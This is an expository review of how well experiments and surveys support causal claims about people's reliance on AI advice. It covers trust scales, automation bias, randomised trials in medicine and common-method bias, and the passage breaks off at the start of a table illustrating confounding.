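# Do interventions change how people rely on AI? Causal weaknesses in the evidence

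## Trust, reliance and what an experiment must show

Reliance on AI is whether people follow, change or reject an AI system's output when the decision is theirs to make. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study it because AI systems now advise people in hospitals, courts and offices, and because the advice is sometimes wrong. Much of the research tests ways to help people rely on AI better. Researchers draw causal claims from it, such as that an explanation, a warning or a training course changes what people do. Whether the evidence supports these claims depends on what the terms mean and what the researchers compared.

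A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and thinks it harmless, but an AI system rates it as suspicious. Her trust is her attitude towards the system, usually measured with a questionnaire. Her reliance is whether she follows the rating in her report. Adopting a wrong rating would be overreliance, and rejecting a correct one would be underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms this way and gives an example in which attitude and behaviour differ. A judge may distrust COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but still base a sentence on it because the judge has no alternative or wants to pass on some of the responsibility.

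Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators studied it in simulated cockpits, and her report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two errors it may produce. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite conflicting evidence. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias is a proposed cause of overreliance, which is a behaviour that can also have other causes. For example, a radiologist who studies a hard image for ten minutes and then agrees with a wrong rating has over-relied, but probably not because of a failure to check.

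Some researchers judge reliance by a person's strategy rather than by the outcome of each case. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. By the definition above, someone who follows the AI when it makes a rare error has over-relied, even though following it was the sensible choice. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, take this example from Fok and Weld, who would judge the person's strategy by its expected outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a similar but formal definition. Their benchmark is how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI when the person and the AI disagree. Siding with the AI more often than that is overreliance, and siding with it less often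 is underreliance.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. In many experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet Guo and colleagues point out that when researchers sort the errors case by case, they often trace most of the loss to wrong outputs that people accepted, and report overreliance. Most studies use the case-by-case definition. It fits chatbots less well than ratings on a scale, because a long answer can be partly right and a doctor can accept only part of it.

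### Calibration and the human in the loop

The idea that trust should match performance is older than modern AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, gave it the form the field still uses, and they credit earlier work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. They started from accidents in which people relied too much on automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

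Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Calibration alone is a rather weak requirement, and they add two more. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in systems' capability. *Specificity* is whether that trust varies across particular functions and moments or applies only to the system as a whole. A radiologist who knows that her AI system is right on 80% of images, and who trusts every rating to exactly that degree, has calibrated trust but doesn't know which ratings to reject. For that she needs discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, which a general rise or fall in her trust will not give her.

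Trust alone does not determine what a person does. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

These questions matter to more than specialists because institutions count on people to catch AI systems' errors. Keeping a "human in the loop", or having a person review AI output before it takes effect, is a common safeguard in policy and practice. It works only if the reviewer rejects wrong output more readily than right output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that this safeguard assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024)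 treats automation bias as the downside of keeping a human in the loop, because it erodes the user's ability to control the system meaningfully.

Hence the many attempts to change reliance by design:

- Explanations give the user reasons for an output, or material with which to check it.
- Confidence displays show how likely the output is to be right, by a number, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".
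- Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept the output, for example by answering first or waiting.
- Warnings tell people that the system makes mistakes.
- Training teaches them how it fails, sometimes by letting them meet its errors in practice sessions.
- Incentives reward them for being right.

Researchers disagree on how well these interventions work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But *Check the box!*, a study of automated personnel selection, cites experiments in which people who had encountered system errors during training later checked the output more. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They coded the effect of the intervention as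 positive in seven, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six.

### What a causal effect is

Suppose the radiologist's AI system can show an explanation with its rating. Y(1) is 1 if she would judge the image correctly with the explanation, and 0 if she would not. Y(0) is defined in the same way for her judgment without the explanation. Statisticians call these two values her potential outcomes. The effect of the explanation on her judgment of this image is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). If she would be right with the explanation and wrong without it, the effect is 1. If she would be right either way, the effect is 0, no matter how helpful she found the explanation.

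Nobody can observe the difference an explanation makes to a single radiologist, because she reads the image either with the explanation or without it, and the other outcome never happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Testing her twice solves the problem only if the first reading doesn't affect the second, and a radiologist who has already seen an image and its explanation cannot easily forget them.

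Holland's statistical way out is to give up on the individual and ask about the average. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over a population. The right-hand side needs no one to be in two states at once. One set of radiologists can supply the first average and another set the second.

But an average effect can hide opposite effects on different people. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, imagine a family of 20 Greek gods and relatives who may each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the operation and ten without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six of them and save six others. An explanation that prevented errors by some radiologists and caused errors by as many others would likewise show no average effect on accuracy.

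The two sets of radiologists must also be alike, which studies without random assignment fail to ensure. Suppose a hypothetical hospital lets its staff switch explanations on or off. It has 100 senior radiologists, who catch 60% of the AI system's errors, and 100 juniors, who catch 20%. The explanations have no effect on these rates, but 80 of the seniors switch them on and only 20 of the juniors do. Users of explanations therefore catch 52% of the errors on average, and non-users catch 28%. A survey of this hospital would find a gap of 24 percentage points in favour of explanations. Seniority is a confounder because it influences both who uses explanations and who catches errors, which creates an association between the two.

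If a coin toss decides who sees explanations, about half the seniors and half the juniors land in each group, both groups catch about 40%, and the gap disappears. This works even if the researcher never measured or thought of seniority. A coin toss is also unrelated to diligence, eyesight and mood, so the groups differ in these only by chance, and chance differences tend to be small in large groups. Statisticians say that random assignment *identifies* the average effect, which means that researchers can learn that effect from the data, and not merely an association. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate.

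Even with random assignment, researchers must still choose the estimand, the effect they want to estimate. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other condition. Hernán and Robins make a similar point about treatments that come in several versions: "the effect of aspirin" has no definite meaning until someone states the dose, the duration and the alternative. "The effect of explanations" also has no definite meaning until someone states the type of explanation and the alternative. A list of five possible diagnoses and a step-by-step argument for one of them are both explanations, and an experiment could compare either with an AI diagnosis without an explanation or with no AI at all.

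### Three causal questions

Studies of reliance often conflate three questions: whether AI output changes people's decisions, whether an intervention changes that influence, and whether that change improves the decisions. Let U be the average result for people who decide unaided, A the average for people who see AI output, and I the average for people who see the same output with the intervention.

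For the first question, the outcome is how often people give the answer that the AI proposed, and the comparison is A − U. This requires an unaided arm, a randomly assigned group that decides the same cases without AI output, because people often reach the AI's answer on their own. An early experiment by Skitka shows the value of such a group, although its outcome was whether people noticed events. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft in which 100 events called for a response. One group had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events, and the other had only the gauges. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, against 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. Without the second group, the experiment could not have shown whether the aid caused the misses.

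Many medical experiments compare right AI output with wrong output instead. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These large gaps leave little doubt that the suggestions influenced the ratings, but each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

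The same difficulty affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The trial shows that faulty advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice does. It does not show how the physicians would have done with no advice. The two averages could have been about the same without any automation bias, if physicians would have scored 62% unaided, gained 23 points wherever the advice was sound and ignored every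 faulty recommendation.

The second question is whether an intervention changes the influence of the AI output. That influence is A − U without the intervention and I − U with it, so the change is (I − U) − (A − U) = I − A. Because U cancels, the study needs only two groups, both with AI output and one with the intervention. This works for explanations and confidence displays, which can't be shown without AI output. But a training course or a forced delay might also improve a physician's unaided judgment. To test one of these, the study needs the unaided group and a fourth group that gets the intervention without AI output. Otherwise, a general improvement in diagnosis could be mistaken for better use of AI.

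Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a two-group comparison of this kind. Seventy-two physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and three of those recommendations contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored significantly higher, which shows that the two additions together improved diagnoses made with this advice. But the traffic light gave physicians new information about each case, so the scores alone do not show whether they scrutinised the recommendations more closely or simply deferred to the colour.

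The third question also uses the comparison I − A, but the outcome is now the number of correct decisions across right and wrong outputs together. Less overreliance is not enough, because users may also reject more right answers. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones follows 90% of them. The user accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions. A warning then lowers the rate of following to 70%. Accepted errors fall from 18 to 14, so a paper could truthfully report less overreliance. But the user now rejects 24 right answers instead of 8, and correct decisions drop to 62. If the AI had been right on only 50 questions, the user would have made 50 correct decisions with or without the warning, so the mix of right and wrong outputs in an experiment can determine how an intervention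 is judged.

An experiment can show whether the person and the AI together beat either of them alone only if it also measures U and the accuracy of the AI by itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of fifty physicians with all of these figures. The median score was 76% for physicians who worked with a language model and 74% for those who worked without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

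Few trials contain the comparisons for all three questions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with a diagnosis from GPT-4, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. The plain diagnosis raised accuracy over no AI by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), so its benefit remains uncertain. Step-by-step reasoning added another 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). When both the diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the output in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain version, so the reasoning does not seem to have improved accuracy by making them harder to mislead.

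Another possible explanation is that GPT-4's diagnoses were more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right on 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% without, a difference of one case in twenty, which could change a radiologist's score by up to 5 points. The reasoning format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the output. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which the output was equally correct in every format, they found no significant advantage for the reasoning, though they note that this discards the cases where AI support made the larger difference. Random assignment made the groups of radiologists comparable, but the groups received different diagnoses as well as different explanations, so the 7.2 points are the effect of both.

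## What people say about trust and what they do

A questionnaire is the quickest way to find out whether an explanation or a warning has changed anything, so researchers often measure trust and draw conclusions about reliance. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists several studies that do the reverse, treating how often people follow a system as a measure of their trust in it. Both inferences are sound only if trust and reliance are closely related.

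### How a trust scale works

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the others express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". The researcher reverses the ratings of the five distrust statements so that a high number always means trust, then averages all 12. If a radiologist rates her AI system 3 on each of the five distrust statements and 5 on the other seven, each 3 becomes a 5 and her trust score is 5.

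In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) validated the 12 statements by testing whether trust scores respond to how trustworthy a system is and whether they predict what trust ought to predict. In their first study, 270 Americans each read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Average trust in the phone assistant was 5.03 when it had found the reader a good plan and 3.38 when it had recommended one with poor reception. A second study, with another 270 people, varied honesty instead of performance. Trust fell to 2.83 when the assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without telling the reader.

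Twelve statements are too many to put to someone after every decision, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short form with three, which cover a person's confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. They tested it on 362 more people. When the stories differed in the assistant's performance, the good assistant scored 5.22 on the short form and the bad one 2.66, a wider gap than on the full scale.

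Participants also rated statements about what they would do, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Across the four studies, trust scores and a few other variables together accounted for 70% to 88% of the variation in these intentions. That is a very close fit, but participants only read a paragraph and imagined what they would do, without using an AI system. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions. Part of the fit also comes from the method. The same person rated the intention statements and similar trust statements, such as "I can trust the AI assistant" from the short form, within minutes, which can inflate a correlation through common-method bias. McGrath and colleagues also chose the three short-form statements partly because ratings of them had correlated strongly with intentions in the first two studies.

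It is also unclear whether the scale measures one thing or two. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), another validation study, found that the statements fall into two groups, trust and distrust, and argues that these are distinct attitudes. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups but could not rule out that the split comes from the wording, because all the distrust statements are negative. If the attitudes are distinct, an intervention could reduce distrust without raising trust, and a single average would hide the difference. Adapting the scale is also risky, as *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation.

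### Trust scores and actual choices

Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, compared the 12-statement scale with a measure closer to behaviour. Each of 385 British participants read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice from an AI model and chose again. The advice contradicted the first choice of 146 participants, who could either switch to the advised option or keep their original choice.

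The correlation between trust score and switching was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39). A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so an r of 0.24 corresponds to about 6%. The gap between this and the 70% to 88% for intentions is partly due to the studies' designs. McGrath and colleagues compared stories about good and bad systems, which spread both trust and intentions widely, whereas everyone in the health study read advice from the same model. Even so, the gap shows that a scale that predicts intentions very well may reveal little about choices.

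Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier experiments that recorded both people's trust in an automated system and their reliance on it, which the review calls "dependence" and which meant agreeing with the system or switching it on. They found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, covers 14 articles and reports an average correlation, weighted by sample size, of 0.15, which means that trust and reliance share about 2% of their variation. (The dissertation's discussion gives 0.13.) Individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people. The experiments were all published between 1992 and 2022, so none of them involved a modern chatbot.

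The review also covers experiments that made the automation more or less reliable. When reliability went up, trust ratings and reliance both rose, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A researcher who saw only the ratings would know the direction of the change in behaviour but would probably overestimate its size.

Trust and reliance can rise or fall together within each person even if the correlation between them across people is close to zero. Suppose three radiologists rate their trust in an AI system at 6, 5 and 4, and follow its suggestions on 60%, 80% and 60% of images. The correlation across the three is zero. Then the system makes some bad mistakes. Each radiologist's trust drops by two points, and the share of images on which each follows the system drops by 20 percentage points. Trust and reliance have fallen together within every person, yet the correlation across the three is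 still zero. A researcher who pooled all six observations, ignoring which radiologist each came from, would find a correlation of 0.56.

Correlations between trust and reliance across people can be low because people differ in skill or use the scale differently, so that one person's 4 is another's 6. An intervention study measures what happens when something changes. The low average correlation in the review therefore does not prove that an intervention that raises trust will leave reliance unchanged. But if trust and reliance rise together, that does not prove that trust drives reliance, because something else may affect both, as when the system's mistakes lowered both in the example.

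### Two recent studies that do find a link

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) report much higher figures in *Adjust for Trust*. Two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a row. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The correlation between this rating and the rate of switching to the assistant's answer on the next problem was between 0.80 and 0.95, counting only problems on which the participant's first answer differed from the assistant's.

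These figures are not comparable with 0.15 or 0.24 because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from averages. They sorted the decisions of all participants in a group by trust level and worked out one switching rate for each level, which removes most of the scatter. Suppose the switching rate rose in a straight line from 20% at a trust of 0 to 60% at a trust of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. Trust would then have a correlation of 1 with the switching rates, but only 0.26 with the individual decisions to switch or not.

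The link could still matter in practice. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They rated their trust before seeing the next problem, so their decision on it cannot have influenced the rating. But these figures pool decisions across doctors, which mixes differences between doctors with changes within each doctor, and nobody assigned the trust levels at random. A doctor who knows less about the conditions might both trust the assistant more and switch to its diagnosis more often. The doctors also learned the right answer after every case, feedback that would help anyone adjust their trust but that few people get at work.

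In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged eight claims, including one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and was wrong on half of them. The workers could use its verdict or choose to do more research, and they could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. After the last claim, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

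Warren and colleagues report these correlations with the trust score:

- With how often a worker used the AI's verdict, r = 0.425. This is the link between trust and reliance.
- With how often a worker named the AI's explanation as a basis for the decision, r = 0.26.
- With how often a worker named the documents as a basis, r = −0.29.

Warren and colleagues then report a *negative* correlation between trust and use of the verdict within each of the three groups of workers: −0.35 for those who saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, −0.17 for those who saw explanations of its verdict and −0.35 for those who saw neither. The overall correlation could still be positive, but only if the groups differed widely in both trust and use of the verdict. However, they used the verdict on similar shares of claims (52%, 58% and 54%), and the study found no effect of the explanations on trust. The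 most likely cause is a labelling error. The three negative figures average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they probably belong to that comparison. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study and confusingly renames the trust score "subjective reliance", although it still comes from the questionnaire.

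The correlation of 0.425 across people is moderate, and higher than the average in Patton's review. It has two weaknesses as evidence that trust causes reliance. The workers rated their trust at the end, so some may have reported more trust because they had found the verdicts usable. The correlation also combines uses of correct verdicts, 73% of which the workers used, with uses of wrong ones, 36% of which they used, so a high trust score might go with using more of either.

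### Why the two part

People may rely on a system they distrust because they have nothing better. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as shallow, prone to inventing facts and "terrible at math". They used it anyway. One student said that at two in the morning, "AI is my only option". Improving these students' trust would change their reliance little, because they use AI at hours when they have no tutor.

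Time pressure and heavy workloads could have a similar effect, since a person with too much to do may accept output they would otherwise check. But Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and recorded both trust and behaviour, and their results conflict. In one, people under a heavier load reported less trust in the automation but also spent less time looking at the task it was handling.

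Whether people rely on a system also depends on how much they trust themselves. Two physicians may both rate their trust in an AI system as 5, but the one with less confidence in her own diagnoses has more reason to follow it. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own ability. A trust questionnaire alone doesn't measure that self-confidence.

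In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found high reliance despite low trust. Participants discussed five reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. These people rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed it in 61% of the final conversations. Anyone who had concluded that it was always wrong could have picked the other answer. Part of the reason may be that in two of the four experiments, the final question was the one the participant had felt least sure about, and people who are guessing anyway may follow even a poor adviser.

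Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a judgement made case by case. If that is right, questions about a specific piece of advice should predict behaviour better than questions about technology in general, and the results of Kopka and colleagues fit this. Switching to the AI's health advice had a correlation of 0.07 with general willingness to trust technology, 0.24 with trust in the system, and 0.35 with a new scale that includes statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". The confidence intervals for the last two figures overlap. Participants also answered all the questions after deciding, so some may have reported comfort with the advice because they had just taken it. Even if a scale perfectly predicted how often someone follows a system, it would not predict which outputs they follow.

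### When people misjudge their own work with AI

Questionnaires also rely on people being able to observe their own behaviour and its results. The best-known evidence that they can't always do so comes from a study of programming speed. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

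The slowdown no longer holds. In a follow-up by METR (2026) with newer tools, developers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But some developers had declined to take part, or had held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers substantially faster, that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data show, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, adds that developers now rely on AI so much that they refuse to work without it. This refusal is a form of reliance, but it does not show that they accept faulty code.

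The gap between felt and actual speed is still a reason for caution, even though the slowdown no longer is. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. METR doubts that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any subgroup, and many of them would have known about the earlier gap.

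These results concern speed, not reliance. A developer can be quite wrong about how many hours AI saved and still reject every piece of bad code. But people who misjudge how long their own work takes by that much may also misjudge how often they check an AI system's output. Experts' accounts of how far an AI agent influenced them may be unreliable for the same reason.

### What questionnaires remain good for

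Trust matters even where it doesn't change what people do. Patton gives the example of an operator with a heavy workload who distrusts a system but has to depend on it. The conflict may add stress, and the operator may watch the system so closely that other tasks suffer. Someone who trusts the system could do the same work more easily. A hospital about to introduce an AI system has good reason to ask its staff how much they trust it, and only they can answer.

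Trust scores may also be related to how much people check the automation. In Patton's review, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31). This average is shaky because it comes from two studies, one of 35 people and one of six, and Patton left out another study in which participants had to click for extra information and the correlation was positive. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found the same tendency, but only for trust in how well the automation performs, not in how it works or what it is for. The online workers who trusted the fact-checking system less also said more often that they had used the documents. For research on automation bias, a link between trust and checking could be more useful than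 one between trust and agreement.

Questionnaires can help explain differences that a single trust score would hide. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice written in the style of an AI system with advice in the style of an online community. People rated the community style better for its message and safety, but thought its source was less knowledgeable. These differences largely cancelled out, and overall trust in the two styles did not differ significantly. The study recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, recording whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

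## Surveys taken at one moment: common-method bias and confounding

Some of the best-known claims about AI and human judgment, such as that heavy users of AI think less critically, come from surveys. Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning researchers measure everything once and don't assign anyone to use AI. They correlate people's answers about AI, such as how much they use or trust it, with their answers about how carefully they think. A negative correlation could mean that AI makes people think less, but it could also come from the questionnaire itself, from careless thinkers choosing to use AI more, or from some trait that affects both.

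### How a questionnaire can produce a correlation

Common-method bias is the distortion of a correlation because both variables came from the same person, by the same method and at the same time. Imagine an employee who fills in a form about how much she uses AI and how carefully she checks its answers. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, a review of the subject, describe many influences that could affect both sets of answers, including these:

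- **Mood.** An employee who has just received praise from her manager may rate everything more favourably.
- **Agreeing with everything.** Some people tick "agree" whatever the statement. In one study, habits of this kind accounted for 27% of the variation in the size of the correlations between 14 measures used in consumer research.
- **A wish for consistency.** Someone who has just called AI reliable may feel that she ought to report little checking. People also have theories about what goes with what. If she believes that AI makes people lazy and has just reported heavy use, she may describe her own thinking as lazy.
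- **A wish to look good.** She may overstate habits that others admire and understate those they frown on.
- **Similar wording and position.** In one experiment, questions about unrelated things had an average correlation of 0.09 when they stood next to each other and 0.04 when they were six places apart.

To find out how much this matters, Podsakoff and colleagues collected correlations from 59 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When one person rated both variables, the correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as when different people rated them, depending on whether the variables were positive or negative qualities. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a colleague who rates someone's thinking sees only part of it, and poorly informed ratings also lower a correlation.

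A simple model shows how the bias works:

r = (a × b × true correlation) + (m × n)

Here r is the correlation the survey reports. The trait loadings, a and b, are the correlations between each set of answers and what it is meant to measure. The method loadings, m and n, are the correlations between each set of answers and an irrelevant influence, such as mood. The model assumes that the same influence affects both sets of answers and is unrelated to the things being measured.

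Suppose the true correlation between AI use and trust in AI is only 0.10. If both trait loadings are 0.8 and both method loadings are 0.5, the survey will show a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.31. That is about three times the true figure, and 0.25 of it comes from the shared method. Now suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the trait loadings are still 0.8, and the method loadings are only 0.2. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.36, which is too low. Imperfect measurement reduces the correlation to 0.32, and the shared method adds back only 0.04.

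Across seven analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues summarise, what researchers wanted to measure accounted on average for 41% of the variation in questionnaire answers, the measurement method for 24% and random error for 33%. If the same method influence affects both measures, these shares make the formula r = 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24. Two unrelated things would then show a correlation of 0.24. The survey would overstate positive correlations with a true value below about 0.41 and understate those above it.

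In research on AI, the method loadings can also have opposite signs. Suppose people find heavy AI use slightly embarrassing and careful checking admirable. Those who most want to look good will then understate their use and overstate their checking. With method loadings of −0.5 and 0.5, the survey will show a correlation of −0.25 between use and checking even if the two are unrelated. The habit of agreeing with everything instead raises both answers, which could hide a real negative link. Readers therefore cannot correct for common-method bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every correlation.

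### Tests and remedies

The most common check is Harman's single-factor test. Researchers run a factor analysis on the answers to all the questions, which summarizes them with a few underlying dimensions. If the first dimension accounts for less than half of the variation, they conclude that common-method bias is not a problem.

A survey can pass this test and still have common-method bias. Suppose it has five questions about AI use and five about checking, and use and checking are unrelated. Each answer has a loading of 0.7 on what it should measure and 0.4 on a shared tendency to agree. The first dimension then accounts for 44% of the variation, so the survey passes. But the average scores for use and checking have a correlation of 0.22, all of it from the tendency to agree. Failing the test is also weak evidence of bias, because measures of things that are truly related produce one dominant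 dimension too. Podsakoff and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the test.

Some researchers instead add an unnamed "method factor" to their statistical model and check whether the results change. In one simulation, this technique correctly identified whether method effects were present only about 41% of the time.

A marker variable is a question that resembles the others in form but is theoretically unrelated to them, such as how much people like the colour blue. If liking blue correlates with AI use, the correlation probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires, and researchers can subtract that influence. A good marker can detect a general habit of agreeing, but not a wish to seem consistent or a respondent's own theory about AI and laziness, because those affect only questions that seem related. Researchers who suspect a specific influence, such as the wish to look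 good, can measure it with separate questions and adjust for it. Podsakoff and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but it leaves every other influence in place.

They trust changes to the design more. The most effective is to take the two measures from different sources, for example by asking the employee how much she uses AI and using her manager's rating or a computer log to measure how well she checks its output. The employee's mood and her wish to be consistent can then no longer create a correlation between the two measures. However, a manager cannot see her doubts, and a log records only her clicks.

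Researchers can also leave a delay between the two sets of questions, so that people forget their earlier answers and their mood changes. A delay of three weeks to a month lowers correlations appreciably, but an hour does not. In the meta-analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collected, correlations between measures taken at the same time were 0.94 to 1.44 times as large as those between measures taken at different times. A delay therefore helps less than a separate source, probably because someone who tends to agree with everything will still do so a month later.

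### Is the problem exaggerated?

Paul Spector, an organisational psychologist, has long argued that fears about common-method bias are exaggerated, and in 2006 he asked whether it was an "urban legend". His main argument is that if questionnaires produced correlations by themselves, every pair of variables in them would correlate, and many do not.

Podsakoff and colleagues reply that recent studies which found little bias relied heavily on Harman's test and similar techniques, which are poor at detecting it. They add that the bias varies from one pair of variables to another, so its absence from some pairs does not show that others are free of it. Spector's later work supports this view. In 2019, he and his colleagues simulated surveys with several method influences at once and found that correcting for only one could give worse results than no correction. Both sides can therefore accept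 that no single conclusion about the bias applies to all surveys. Each pair of measures has to be checked for a shared influence, and the risk is high when people rate both their use of AI and their own thinking about AI.

In *Estimating the Effect of Common Method Variance*, Sharma, Yetton and Crawford (2009) gathered technology-adoption studies of the link between how useful people find a system and how much they use it, and sorted them by how each study measured use. The correlations were weakest where researchers took use from computer records and strongest where people rated their own use on loosely defined scales. Common-method bias would produce this order, though the studies may also have differed in other ways. Surveys of AI may have the same problem, because they usually rely on people's own ratings of how much they use it.

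### What perfect measurement would not solve

A cross-sectional survey can't establish the direction of causation, even if every answer is accurate. Heavy AI use might make people check less, but people who dislike checking might also choose to use AI more. Trust in an AI system may likewise lead people to check it less, but people who never check it will find few of its errors and so have little reason to distrust it.

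An omitted trait can also be a confounder, as seniority was in the hospital example. Suppose that half of 200 employees enjoy hard thinking, and that AI use has no effect on whether any of the 200 checks facts.

| | Heavy AI users | Light AI users | Share who check facts |
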